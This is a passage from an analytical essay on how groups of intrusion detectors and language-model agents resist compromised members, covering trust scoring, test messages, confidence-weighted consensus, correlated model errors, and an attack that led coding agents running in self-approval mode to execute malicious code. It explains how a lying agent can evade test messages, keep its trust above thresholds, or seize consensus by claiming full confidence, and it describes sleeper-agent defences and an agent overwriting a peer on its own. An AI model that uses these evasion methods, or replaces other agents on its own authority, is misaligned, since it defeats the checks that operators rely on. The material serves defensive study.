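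### When the most trusted member turns

A single member can do a lot of damage even with less than half the total weight. Suppose four members are right 90% of the time and a fifth has a record of 99%, which gives it a weight of 4.60. An attacker then takes over the fifth member and makes it always vote for the wrong answer. If one of the other four is also wrong about an event, the two wrong members outweigh the three right ones by 6.79 to 6.59. The group is therefore right only when all four honest members are, which happens 65.6% of the time. With equal votes, it would be right 94.8% of the time.

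The group gained little in return for this risk. While the fifth member was healthy, the best weights made the group right 99.65% of the time, compared with 99.58% for an equal vote. The weights also show an attacker which member to capture.

The danger begins when one member's weight exceeds the combined weight of two others, which in this group means a record better than 81 right answers in 82. If the group caps the fifth member's weight just below that point, that member's lie can mislead the group only if two honest members err, as in an equal vote. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* also notes that the optimal weights may be problematic in practice and compares them with bounded ones.

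### Weights from a limited record

In practice, nobody knows the members' accuracy in advance. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) covers the case where a group has to estimate it from past answers. The obvious estimate is the share of answers that were right, but a member that has been right ten times out of ten appears infallible and gets an infinite weight. Adding a few imaginary answers to each record prevents this. With one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, a score of ten out of ten gives a weight of log(11/1), or 2.40, and a hundred out of a hundred gives 4.62.

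The imaginary answers guard against a lucky streak, but not against a member that builds a good record and then misleads the group. In the group above, 81 right answers in a row would give the fifth member more weight than two of the others together. Berend and Kontorovich also prove that infinite weights do no harm when a member really is extremely accurate, but the experts in their model never change.

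A more cautious weight is *p* − ½, which can never exceed one half. The member with the 99% record then has a weight of 0.49 and the others have 0.40 each, so the three correct members outvote the liar and one mistaken member by 1.20 to 0.89. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that when the accuracies are known, these weights never lower a group's accuracy by more than about six percentage points (one sixteenth). When the accuracies have to be estimated, the cautious weights can do better than weights based on the logarithm. In one simulation with five members, the logarithmic weights overtook them only after about 60 past answers per member.

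Real detectors also make the two kinds of error at different rates. In *Effective Acquaintance Management for Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*, Fung, Zhang and Boutaba estimate each peer's detection and false alarm rates separately and combine the reports with Bayes' theorem. In the running example, a detector's alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 18, and its silence divides them by 9.5. According to the paper, most real detectors raise false alarms on fewer than 10% of harmless events but miss 10% to 50% of intrusions, because false alarms damage a product's reputation. An alarm from such a detector is usually stronger evidence than its silence, so a compromised member generally has more influence when it raises a false alarm than when it hides an attack.

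The formula can also produce infinite weights, because it doesn't add imaginary answers to each peer's record. If a peer has never raised a false alarm, its estimated false-alarm rate is zero, and its next alarm outweighs any number of ordinary peers that raise no alarm.

### A trust score built from test messages

*Dirichlet-Based Trust Management for Effective Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks* (Fung, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) describes a fuller system for peers that may lie. Each detector keeps its own trust score for every peer it consults. The score is based on the peer's responses to *test messages*, which are bogus requests for which the detector already has the answer, and to real requests once an administrator has established what happened.

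The detector first grades each answer, which is a peer's rating of how dangerous an event is, from 0 to 1. If the true value is *r* and the peer reports a higher value *a*, its satisfaction score in the simulations is 1 − ((*a* − *r*)/*M*)ᵈ, where *M* is the larger of 1.5*r* and 1 − *r*, and *d* is the difficulty of the test from 0 to 1. If the report is too low, 1.5(*r* − *a*) replaces *a* − *r*, so understating a danger lowers the score more than overstating it by the same amount. For example, if the true value is 0.6 and the difficulty is 0.5, a report of 0.9 scores 0.42 and a report of 0.3 scores 0.29. The same mistake lowers the score more on an easier test. The report of 0.9 would score 0.10 at a difficulty of 0.1 and 0.63 at a difficulty of 0.9.

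Next, the detector rounds each score to one of ten levels and counts how often the peer has reached each level. From these counts, it predicts the peer's future answers using a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard tool for estimating several probabilities at once. The trust score is the average predicted satisfaction. Every peer starts with ten imaginary answers spread evenly over the levels, so a newcomer's trust is about one half. For each unit of time that passes, the detector multiplies the counts by a *forgetting factor*, 0.9 in the simulations, so old answers gradually lose influence.

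The forecast also shows how uncertain the trust score is. The detector subtracts two standard deviations from the trust score to get a cautious score, and consults only peers whose cautious score is at least 0.8. Suppose, for simplicity, that answers are either satisfactory or not and that there is no prior and no forgetting. A peer with nine good answers out of ten has a trust score of 0.90 but a cautious score of 0.72, so the detector ignores it. A peer with 90 good answers out of 100 has the same trust score but a cautious score of 0.84, so the detector consults it.

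Finally, the detector averages the reports of the peers that pass, weighting each by the peer's trust. Since these peers all have trust scores between 0.8 and 1, no report can weigh more than 1.25 times as much as another. In a group of five, the most trusted peer has at most 24% of the total weight, compared with an equal share of 20%. The system largely avoids the problem of the member with the 99% record because it uses trust mainly to decide whom to consult.

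But selecting peers by trust can concentrate influence in two other ways. If only two peers pass the threshold, a compromised one has about half the weight. A very good detector may also advise many others. In a simulation of 30 detectors, Fung and colleagues found that the more expert ones appeared on more of the other detectors' lists. An attacker who captured one of these experts could mislead many detectors at once, even though each also consulted other peers.

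### How quickly trust falls and returns

A simplified version shows how forgetting affects trust when a reliable member starts giving wrong answers. Suppose again that answers are either right or wrong and that there are no imaginary answers, but each new answer now multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.9. After a long perfect record, trust is 1, and each wrong answer then multiplies it by 0.9. The table compares this with a system that keeps every answer at full weight and has recorded 100 right answers.

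| Wrong answers in a row | Trust with forgetting | Trust without forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

With forgetting, the member's trust score falls below a threshold of 0.8 at its third wrong answer. Without it, the member can give 25 wrong answers and still score 0.80. But forgetting also makes trust easier to regain. After seven wrong answers, ten right ones bring the score above 0.8 again, and after three wrong answers, three right ones are enough. A patient attacker can keep the score from ever falling below 0.8 by having the member lie only once in every seven answers.

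Subtracting two standard deviations makes the system much stricter. In this simplified version, the system forgets old answers until the record holds the equivalent of only ten, so one wrong answer after a perfect record lowers the cautious score to 0.72. But an honest member that is right 90% of the time would spend much of its working life shut out, because its trust score would have to exceed about 0.94 to pass.

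More frequent tests reduce this problem by giving the detector more evidence. The system of Fung and colleagues sends 10 or 20 tests a day to a peer near the threshold, but only two to a peer clearly above or below it. This saves messages, but the detector then tests its most influential peers least often. With two tests a day at random times, a peer has a 92% chance of facing none in a given hour. If an attacker needs only one lie during that hour, the trust score will probably change too late to stop the attack.

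### Newcomers, traitors and groups of liars

One threat Fung and colleagues consider is a *newcomer attack*, in which a peer with a bad record registers again under a new identity. In their simulations, a well-behaved newcomer reached a trust score of 0.8 on its first day under an earlier model by Duma and colleagues, in three days under a previous model by Fung's group, and in four to five days under the Dirichlet model. Using more imaginary answers slows this rise, but it also means good new detectors must wait longer before they can contribute. The system adds a probation period, which lasted 30 days in one simulation.

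The betrayal test used seven peers. Six were honest, two each with low, medium and high expertise. The seventh was an expert that answered honestly for 50 days and then sent whichever report would do the most harm. The quality of the combined answer fell sharply on the first day of the betrayal under all three models. It recovered sooner under the two models with forgetting, and the Dirichlet model was slightly faster than its predecessor. The system therefore limits how long a traitor can do damage but does not prevent the initial damage.

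Fung and colleagues rely mainly on an argument to show that their system resists *collusion*, where several peers lie together. Each detector judges its peers only from its own experience, so liars cannot raise one another's trust scores with false praise or ruin an honest peer's score with false complaints. This is an advantage over systems that share reputations, but liars with good records can still give the same wrong answer.

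The closest simulation had several experts among 15 peers lie together for two days and then behave honestly for six. Fung and colleagues varied the share of malicious peers from 0% to 80% and report that the Dirichlet model still detected intrusions very well, even with a dishonest majority. However, only five of the 15 peers were experts, and the malicious peers were among those five. The 80% may therefore mean four of the five experts rather than 12 of the 15 peers, in which case most of the group was honest throughout.

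In another simulation, dishonest peers that exaggerated the danger of events kept more trust than those that understated it, because the satisfaction formula penalises understatement more heavily. That makes sense when the main concern is missed attacks, but it gives more leeway to an attacker who wants the group to isolate healthy machines.

### Who supplies the right answers

A trust score is only as reliable as the answers the detector uses to grade its peers. Fung and colleagues suggest three sources for test messages. A detector can download descriptions of known malware from a central server, reuse past intrusions that an administrator has verified, or take fresh malicious traffic from *honeypots*, decoy machines set up to attract attackers. The central server reintroduces a single point of failure, because an attacker who corrupted its database could make honest peers fail their tests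 and lose trust.

Tests from a database also measure how well a peer recognises old attacks, which is weak evidence of whether it can recognise a new one. Honeypot traffic tests this better, but nobody may know yet whether that traffic is an attack.

With real requests, administrators learn the truth only later, from the effects of the event. A false alarm usually comes to light when somebody inspects the healthy machine, but an intrusion that the group dismissed may go unnoticed for months. Until then, the lying member that reported it as harmless may appear to have been right. The asymmetric penalty in the satisfaction formula cannot correct this, because the detector can't apply it until the error is discovered.

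A group without verified answers can weight its members by agreement instead. In *Towards Group Learning* (2022), judges estimate each expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with it, and weight its vote accordingly. Less competent judges produce less reliable weights. A judge that is right 90% of the time will agree with an expert that is right 99% of the time in 89% of cases, and with one that is right 90% of the time in 82%. For a judge that is right only 60% of the time, the figures are 60% and 58%, so it can barely tell the two experts apart. Weighting by agreement also penalises a lone detector that recognises a new attack, because every judge that misses the attack will count the correct report as a mistake.

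Sharing the records among all members makes them harder to alter. Kolokotronis, Brotsis and colleagues, in *On Blockchain Architectures for Trust-based Collaborative Intrusion Detection*, propose a shared ledger of signed entries. Detectors use it to publish their scores for one another, as well as scores for outside computers with supporting evidence. Other members can then check who gave a score and whether anybody has changed it since, but they can't tell from the ledger whether the score was accurate when it was entered.

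Kolokotronis and colleagues also let peers answer "unsure", so that an honest but weak member need not guess. A compromised member could use this option to avoid tests it might fail, so too many unsure answers pull a peer's score towards the value given to newcomers. Suppose that value is 0.5 and a peer's other answers have earned it a score of 0.95. If one answer in five is "unsure", its score falls to 0.86 with a mild penalty and 0.79 with a stricter one. With a threshold of 0.8, the stricter penalty excludes the peer, even though its unsure answers may have been honest.

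### Tests that a liar can recognise

Test messages catch a lying member only if it can't tell them from real requests. A member that recognised every test could answer all of them correctly and send false reports only in response to real requests. Fung and colleagues try to make the tests hard to distinguish from real requests, and Kolokotronis and colleagues assume that they are indistinguishable.

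Li and Kwok, in *Challenge-based collaborative intrusion detection networks under passive message fingerprint attack*, examine an attack in which malicious members study how a detector sends its messages to work out when they can lie without being caught. For example, a detector might send a real request to all its peers at once but test them one at a time. Two malicious peers could then compare messages. If both had received the same one, it would probably be a real request, and they could lie about it. Li and Kwok found that the attack could still work after the sender improved its strategy, and that the malicious members could keep their reputations.

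That attack needs several members working together, but a single compromised member may also be able to recognise test questions. Detectors normally ask only about events they can't classify, so a question about malware that any up-to-date detector should recognise is probably a test. The compromised member could answer easy questions correctly and lie only about difficult ones, where honest mistakes are more common and the satisfaction formula is more lenient.

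The member may be able to keep a high score despite its lies, even if it can't recognise tests perfectly. In the simplified model with forgetting, it could lie in one answer out of seven without its score dropping below 0.8. If real requests make up less than a seventh of its messages and are spread out evenly, it can lie about all of them, even if an administrator later marks every lie as wrong.

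Li, Meng and colleagues have proposed two countermeasures. *Identifying Passive Message Fingerprint Attacks via Honey Challenge* adds "honey challenges", which are meant to expose members that treat tests and real requests differently. *Towards Securing Challenge-Based Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks via Message Verification* proposes message verification. A detector could also reuse, as tests, real requests whose answers an administrator has since confirmed. These would look real because they once were, although a peer that had received one before might have a record of it.

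### Confidence that members claim for themselves

Language-model agents may face a new kind of question each time, so an agent's record may not predict how well it will answer the current one. Some groups therefore weight agents by their confidence in their current answers. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, CP-WBFT. Either the agent states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer, or a small program examines the model's internal activity as it answers and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The program learns to do this from earlier right and wrong answers.

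The group then decides in two stages. First, each agent adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident than it is. Then the group selects the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie. Suppose six agents report "harmless" with a confidence of 0.95 and a seventh reports "attack" with a confidence of 1. If every agent hears all the others, the six adopt the seventh agent's answer in the first stage. Even if they kept their own answers, the seventh agent's answer would win in the second stage, because its average confidence of 1 is higher than 0.95. A lying agent that always claims full confidence can therefore control the decision.

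Zheng and colleagues report that a group with six "Byzantine" agents out of seven chose the right answer to every question when the method used the models' internal activity. But the Byzantine agents were weaker models that did not lie about their confidence. Each task also had only ten questions, which the researchers had chosen because the stronger models did well on them and the weaker ones did badly. The tests therefore show that the method can find one good agent among several weak ones, but not that it can resist an attacker.

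The stated numbers were less helpful even when no agent lied. On ten safety questions, with every agent hearing all the others, the group that relied on these numbers was right only 30% of the time. A reading of a model's internal activity would be harder to fake, provided someone other than the agent takes it. An attacker who controls the agent's computer could send a false reading as easily as a false number.

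### Scores that the receiver assigns

Self-Anchored Consensus, the method of Lee and colleagues, does not use an agent's claims about its own confidence. Each agent answers the question, uses its own model to score that answer between 0 and 1, and then scores its neighbours' answers in the same way. It discards the worst answers that score below its own, up to *F* of them, where *F* is the number of bad neighbours it should withstand. It then reads the remaining answers with their scores and writes a new answer, or keeps its old one if none of them is better. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.

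The method resembles W-MSR, but it removes answers only from the low end of the scale, because a high score is supposed to indicate a good answer. It also needs much more computation. Each agent calls its model once at the start and twice in every round, so seven agents make 91 calls over six rounds.

Lee and colleagues compared the two methods in groups of four strong agents, two weak ones and one liar. The liar gave answers prepared with a weak model and always claimed a confidence of 1. The table shows the agents' average accuracy, including the liar's, before and after six rounds when every agent heard all the others.

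| Test | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions, GPT-5 and GPT-4o | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| 100 maths problems, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| 500 maths problems, small Qwen models | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| Five commonsense tests, small Qwen models | 46.7% → 34.7% | 46.9% → 48.9% |

On the 30 commonsense questions, a majority vote after the last round would have been right 83.3% of the time with Self-Anchored Consensus and 16.7% of the time with CP-WBFT. With so few questions, the 83.3% score has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Self-Anchored Consensus also did better on the larger tests, though by less.

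The unchanged figure of 69.5% partly depends on when the experiment stopped. The strong agents started at 83.3%, fell to 66.7% after the first round, were at 70.0% after the fifth and returned to 83.3% after the sixth. Self-Anchored Consensus clearly limited the liar's influence, but its effect on honest agents varied from round to round.

CP-WBFT, the method that relied on claimed confidence, still performed poorly with better models. In a test on mathematics competition problems, Lee and colleagues combined four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol with three liars. The honest agents initially answered every question correctly, but their accuracy fell to 10% under CP-WBFT and to 93% under Self-Anchored Consensus. CP-WBFT's rule replaced the honest agents' answers with those of more confident neighbours, so the liars did not have to convince them.

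Self-Anchored Consensus depends on the honest agents' judgement, which a skilled attacker can influence. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of liar. In the exam debates described earlier, Ju and colleagues tried both methods against their trained insider, and neither recovered much of the lost accuracy. Self-Anchored Consensus also keeps no record from one question to the next, so an agent that has lied twenty times is treated the same as one that never has. A group could both check each answer and keep trust scores, which would let it catch an obvious lie from a trusted member and ignore a persuasive one from a member with a bad record.

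Without any attacker, a weak member can also misuse the scores. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give low scores to its neighbours' correct answers, discard those answers and remain wrong.

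## Weaknesses that members share

The earlier guarantees hold only if no more than *f* members are bad, but a single cause can spoil several members at once. Five agents that run the same language model may all misread the same disguised command. Five detectors that take their attack patterns from one threat feed all lack any pattern the supplier has left out, and a faulty update can disable all five within minutes. The number of bad members then jumps from zero to five, and a design that tolerates only one bad member gives no protection. The fifth premise excludes this case by assuming that members do not fail together.

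### A ceiling that more members cannot raise

A majority of the five detectors in the running example catches 99.1% of intrusions when their errors are independent. Now suppose that 5% of intrusions exploit a weakness common to all five detectors, so all five miss them, and that the detectors perform as before on the other 95%. The group then catches 0.95 × 99.1%, or 94.2%, which is slightly worse than the result for the independent group with one liar.

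Adding more detectors of the same kind barely helps. Eleven catch 94.97% of cases, and no number of them can catch more than 95%, because they all miss the remaining 5%. Changing the voting threshold doesn't help either, since even the any-one rule needs one member to raise the alarm.

Testing the detectors one at a time would not reveal the shared weakness. If each still catches 90% of intrusions but half of its misses come from that weakness, the majority catches only 94.9%. The formula that Batra and colleagues used for three agents can be extended to *n* members, who count as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent voters. Here the correlation ρ is 0.47, so five detectors count as 1.7 voters and a thousand count as 2.1.

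The 5% is also an average over whatever intrusions happen to arrive. An attacker who discovers the weakness can use it every time, and the group will detect none of those intrusions.

Shared faults can also cause false alarms. If a bad update makes all five detectors flag the same 1% of harmless events, the share of harmless events that trigger a false alarm under majority vote rises from 0.12% to 1.1%. Requiring all five to agree still leaves false alarms on 1% of harmless events.

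### Programs written separately

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The method assumes that programs written independently will fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a large test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

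Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million.

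Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one particular program from Irvine failed every one of those times too. Independent failures would probably not have coincided even once. A three-way vote that included both would have been no more reliable than the Virginia program alone.

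Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the shared faults look like natural mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct on paper but can fail in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can form a straight line in two ways. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same mistakes. For detectors, the hard part is presumably an attack that closely resembles normal work.

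Voting still had some value. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, so a majority of all 27 would have been right on every test. Knight and Leveson conclude that a group of versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they do not reject the method. They also warn that the result may not extend beyond this one problem, for which the longest program had 1,004 lines. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of misstating what it did.

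### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect among language models. They used data from two public leaderboards. On one run by Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and on Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

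On the Hugging Face questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Helm, it was 60%, compared with 33%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, though, so random choice is a weak baseline. Errors in the official answers would also inflate the figures, because two models that agreed on the right answer would both be marked wrong.

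Using models from different companies reduced shared mistakes only modestly. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company shared a wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face questions and 2 points more often on Helm. Accuracy mattered more than company on Helm, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with an average model's mistakes about 5.5 points more often. Kim and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues also found more similar mistakes among more capable models. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but if the pattern has held, the stronger models of 2026 share even more mistakes.

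Models from different companies can make nearly identical mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An owner who chose both for variety would have gained almost nothing.

These percentages don't apply directly to the calculation for five detectors. An alarm has only two possible verdicts, so two detectors that are both wrong always agree. The reliability of a vote depends on how often detectors are wrong at the same time, which the percentages don't measure because they cover only questions that both models got wrong.

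A hiring simulation in the same paper more closely resembles a group of detectors. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. An intrusion that every detector dismisses is like an applicant whom every firm rejects, although all 20 firms may be right to reject someone who doesn't suit the job.

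Shared mistakes also distort the grades that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues used the strongest model from each company to grade other models' answers. These graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked as correct any mistake they would have made too. A group that bases trust weights on such grades will give extra influence to members that share the grader's weaknesses.

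### One method against two developers' agents

An attacker can also exploit a weakness that different products share. In *Double Agents* (AI Now Institute, July 2026), Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf demonstrate an attack on AI agents that are checking outside software for security problems. The attack gets the agents to run malicious code on their own users' computers.

The products were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*, and both were in modes that let the agent approve its own commands. Milanov and Khlaaf tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the same method worked on all four without changes. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had replied to ITPro's request for comment when the article appeared.

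Someone who put both products in one group to avoid depending on a single developer would therefore have had no protection against this method if both agents had examined the same software. The same attack would have compromised both agents, and neither would have been a suspicious outlier if the attacker made them report the same thing.

The AI Now Institute attributes the weakness to the design of language models, which it says cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. If that is right, every defender built on a language model has this weakness, and the institute advises organisations not to use such agents for cyber defence. But the proof of concept covered only four models from two companies, which is a narrow basis for a claim about all language models. It also shows only that the attack can work, not how often it does. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told ITPro that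 the finding should not rule out AI for defensive work.

Agents with different models may also rely on the same tools. Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, its memory, its tools and the wider ecosystem of suppliers, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. By that reasoning, if five different models search the logs through one program, an attacker who corrupts that program could mislead all five. A shared tool can also mislead agents without being corrupted, as AIDA's incomplete search showed.

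### A false report that returns as confirmation

Members can also fail together because they copy one another. VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with many companies' antivirus products, shares information on suspicious files with security companies. *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2018) calls it a "multi-directional threat intelligence feed". A company whose scanner contributes a verdict can therefore see its competitors' verdicts.

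The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky tested what happens when one of those verdicts is false. In Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, the company says it created 20 harmless files, made its scanner flag ten of them as malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. Ten days later, other companies were flagging all ten, with up to 14 companies flagging a single file. An earlier test by a German computer magazine had used one clean file and one false detection by Kaspersky. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged that file.

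Kaspersky accepted that in some cases the other scanners had probably flagged the file through their own overcautious rules rather than by copying. Results for the other ten files could have shown how often this happened, but the company's account does not include them.

Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky, reported something similar. Its head, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and said they were clean. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and a week later half of the products did. Dr.Web itself had never flagged them.

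Kaspersky blamed cheap product tests for leading companies to copy verdicts without checking them. The tests used hundreds of thousands of files. Testers could not examine them all, so they partly relied on other scanners' verdicts, and a product could lose marks for correctly ignoring a harmless file. Copying also saves work, and it can protect customers when the original verdict is right. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, researchers from Kaspersky and its competitor ESET defended using multiple scanners as a starting point for closer analysis, but not as a substitute for it.

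Outsiders can exploit the habit. Kaspersky Lab (2015) reported that in 2012 an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, causing false detections at several companies, including Kaspersky. Former employees had told Reuters that Kaspersky itself sabotaged competitors after its 2010 experiment. The company denied this and said that nobody knew who was behind the 2012 files.

The damage grows when a detector treats copied verdicts as independent. In the running example, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 18. If one event in twenty is an attack, one alarm raises the probability from 5% to 49%. A second independent alarm would raise it to 94%, and a third to 99.7%. But if the second and third detectors only copied the first, the probability is still 49%. If the first detector was wrong and consults the other two to check its finding, it receives two copies of its own mistake and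 counts them as confirmations.

If members record their verdicts before reading anyone else's, they cannot copy each other within a case, but they can still repeat a false verdict that reached them earlier through a shared feed. Members would also have to record where each verdict came from, so that the group could count several copies of one analysis as one report. A compromised member could lie about its source, but most copying does not involve a lie, and honest members have no reason to hide their sources.

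### The price of variety

A group can reduce common failures by using different models, suppliers and data. This may be worthwhile even if the new members are worse. Five fully independent detectors that each catch only 80% of intrusions catch 94.2% by majority vote, the same rate as the five better detectors that share the 5% weakness. But the new detectors must not raise more false alarms, and Knight and Leveson's results suggest that full independence is too much to expect.

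In Kim and colleagues' data, accurate language models made the most similar mistakes, so a designer who wants models that make different mistakes may have to accept less accurate ones.

Variety also gives an attacker more ways in. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of finding a usable flaw in any one product. If all five detectors are the same product, the attacker has a 2% chance of capturing all of them. With five different products whose flaws are independent, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of capturing at least one, but only about a one in 13,000 chance of capturing the three needed to control a majority vote. If any one detector can raise the alarm, the same variety makes an attacker almost five times as likely to be able to force false alarms. Variety therefore suits a majority vote much better than a rule that lets one member decide.

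How products are distributed among the detectors matters as much as how many there are. If three of the five detectors run the same model, one flaw in it can still compromise a majority. A majority vote of five can withstand any single failure or compromise only if no more than two members share any one model, feed, update system or administrator account. Byzantine agreement among five members tolerates only one bad member, so no two members may share any of these.

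Cost used to be another obstacle, because *N* separately written programs cost about *N* times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. But versions written by one model, or by several similar models, may well contain the same mistakes.

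Knight and Leveson advise against leaving diversity to chance. They point out that hardware designers look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent those failures. A security team could combine detectors that examine different evidence, such as network traffic and changes to files, or pair a language-model agent with an ordinary program that follows fixed rules. An attack that one misses may still leave traces that the other can detect.

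Different programs can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in Gothenburg, Sweden, where two programs control the signals and any disagreement turns the lights red, because a stopped train is usually safe. Defenders rarely have a default that safe, but they can send a disagreement to a human analyst.

It is difficult to prove that a group is diverse enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability that life-critical software requires. A security team can use a much coarser test. If five detectors each miss one intrusion in ten and fail independently, all five will miss the same intrusion only once in 100,000. If the team runs 300 varied attacks and all five detectors miss even two or three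 of the same ones, they almost certainly share a weakness. A clean result is less informative, because the test can reveal only weaknesses that those 300 attacks exploit, and a real attacker may exploit a different one.

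## Removing a member and limiting what the group can do

When one of the premises fails, a group can still remove the member causing the trouble or limit the damage from a wrong decision. Removal seems more thorough, but a bad member can also mislead the group about which member to remove.

### One invalid signature

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) describes an imaginary half-minute in the operation of an agent like those in the AICA project. The agent, Blue-17, detects malware on the military device it guards. It asks its command post for instructions, but the enemy is disrupting communications and no answer comes. It then asks two peers, Blue-19 and Blue-23. When they don't answer in time either, it acts alone and diverts the malware's traffic to a decoy. A late reply from Blue-23 arrives with an invalid signature. Blue-17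 rejects the message, concludes that Blue-23 may be compromised, quarantines Blue-23 and overwrites it with a fresh copy of itself.

Blue-17 is right to reject the message, but a bad signature is weak evidence that Blue-23 is compromised. An attacker who controlled Blue-23 would probably have its key and could sign correctly. Jamming might have damaged the message, or somebody else might have sent it in Blue-23's name. If a bad signature is enough to expel an agent, an outsider who controls no agents can get a healthy one overwritten by sending one badly signed message.

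Blue-17 is more cautious with the malware than with its peer, Blue-23. It diverts the malware's traffic to a decoy because it isn't confident in its own assessment. It could have shown similar caution with Blue-23 by ignoring its messages until it sent one with a valid signature. De Lucia and colleagues also suggest that several nodes should approve before an agent copies itself to another device. They propose this to stop defensive agents from spreading out of control, but it would also prevent one agent from replacing another on its own authority.

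### Evidence against a member

Two contradictory messages with valid signatures from the same member are good grounds for suspending it, because either an attacker has its key or it is malfunctioning. Wrong answers to test messages are much worse evidence, since they may show only that a member is weak. Complaints from other members are worse still, since a compromised member can invent them.

A compromised member can also persuade a healthy one to repeat a false claim, so that the healthy one gets blamed. Removing the healthy member would leave the compromised one in the group. *PropGuard* (2026), a method for diagnosing language-model agents, therefore checks whether the problem started with the agent itself, the messages it received or its tools. The method clears an agent that expresses genuine uncertainty and doesn't push a particular wrong answer, but a careful attacker could imitate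 that behaviour.

Questioning a suspected agent may not reveal whether it is at fault. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) describes a system that questions agents with prompts based on the Reid technique, a police interrogation method that critics blame for false confessions. Language-model agents may respond to false accusations in a similar way. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes tests in which an agent is falsely accused of causing a fault and cannot access the evidence that would clear it. The agent should leave its correct work alone and ask for the missing evidence, but the study finds that agents can damage that work instead. A false accusation can therefore do harm even if the group expels nobody.

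Sometimes no member is at fault. Imani and Lan (2026) argue in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* that an attacker can feed agents slightly misleading information so that each acts reasonably on what it knows but the team as a whole fails. They report no experiment, but the two-to-two splits among honest detectors show that such an attack might need little misleading information.

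Even a correct expulsion may help less than expected. Suppose the five detectors of the running example expel a compromised member that always votes against the truth. A majority of the remaining four still requires three alarms, and the expelled member never flagged intrusions anyway, so the group catches 94.8% of them, as before. False alarms do fall, from 1.4% to 0.05% of harmless events. If the compromised member instead gets a healthy detector expelled, the group catches only 72.9% of intrusions, the same share as when a healthy detector's report arrives too late. Replacing the compromised member with a healthy detector would restore the original 99.1%.

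The group could require two accusers before it expels anyone. A single liar would then have to mislead at least one healthy member first.

### Expulsion with a replacement

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that expels and replaces agents to defend against *sleeper agents*, which behave well until a trigger sets them off. The system represents the group as a graph, with agents as points and the permitted channels between them as lines. Each agent has a trust score between 0 and 1, starting at 1.

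A small language model screens every instruction that passes between agents. It lets clearly harmless instructions through and refers the rest to a jury of trusted agents whose roles fit the subject. Each juror rates the risk from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.85 counts as a vote that the instruction is harmful. The system weights each vote by the juror's trust score and stated confidence. An agent loses far more trust for an unsafe instruction than it gains for a safe one. When an agent's score falls below 0.3, the system creates a replica with the same role but without the old memory, connects it to the same neighbours and cuts off the original.

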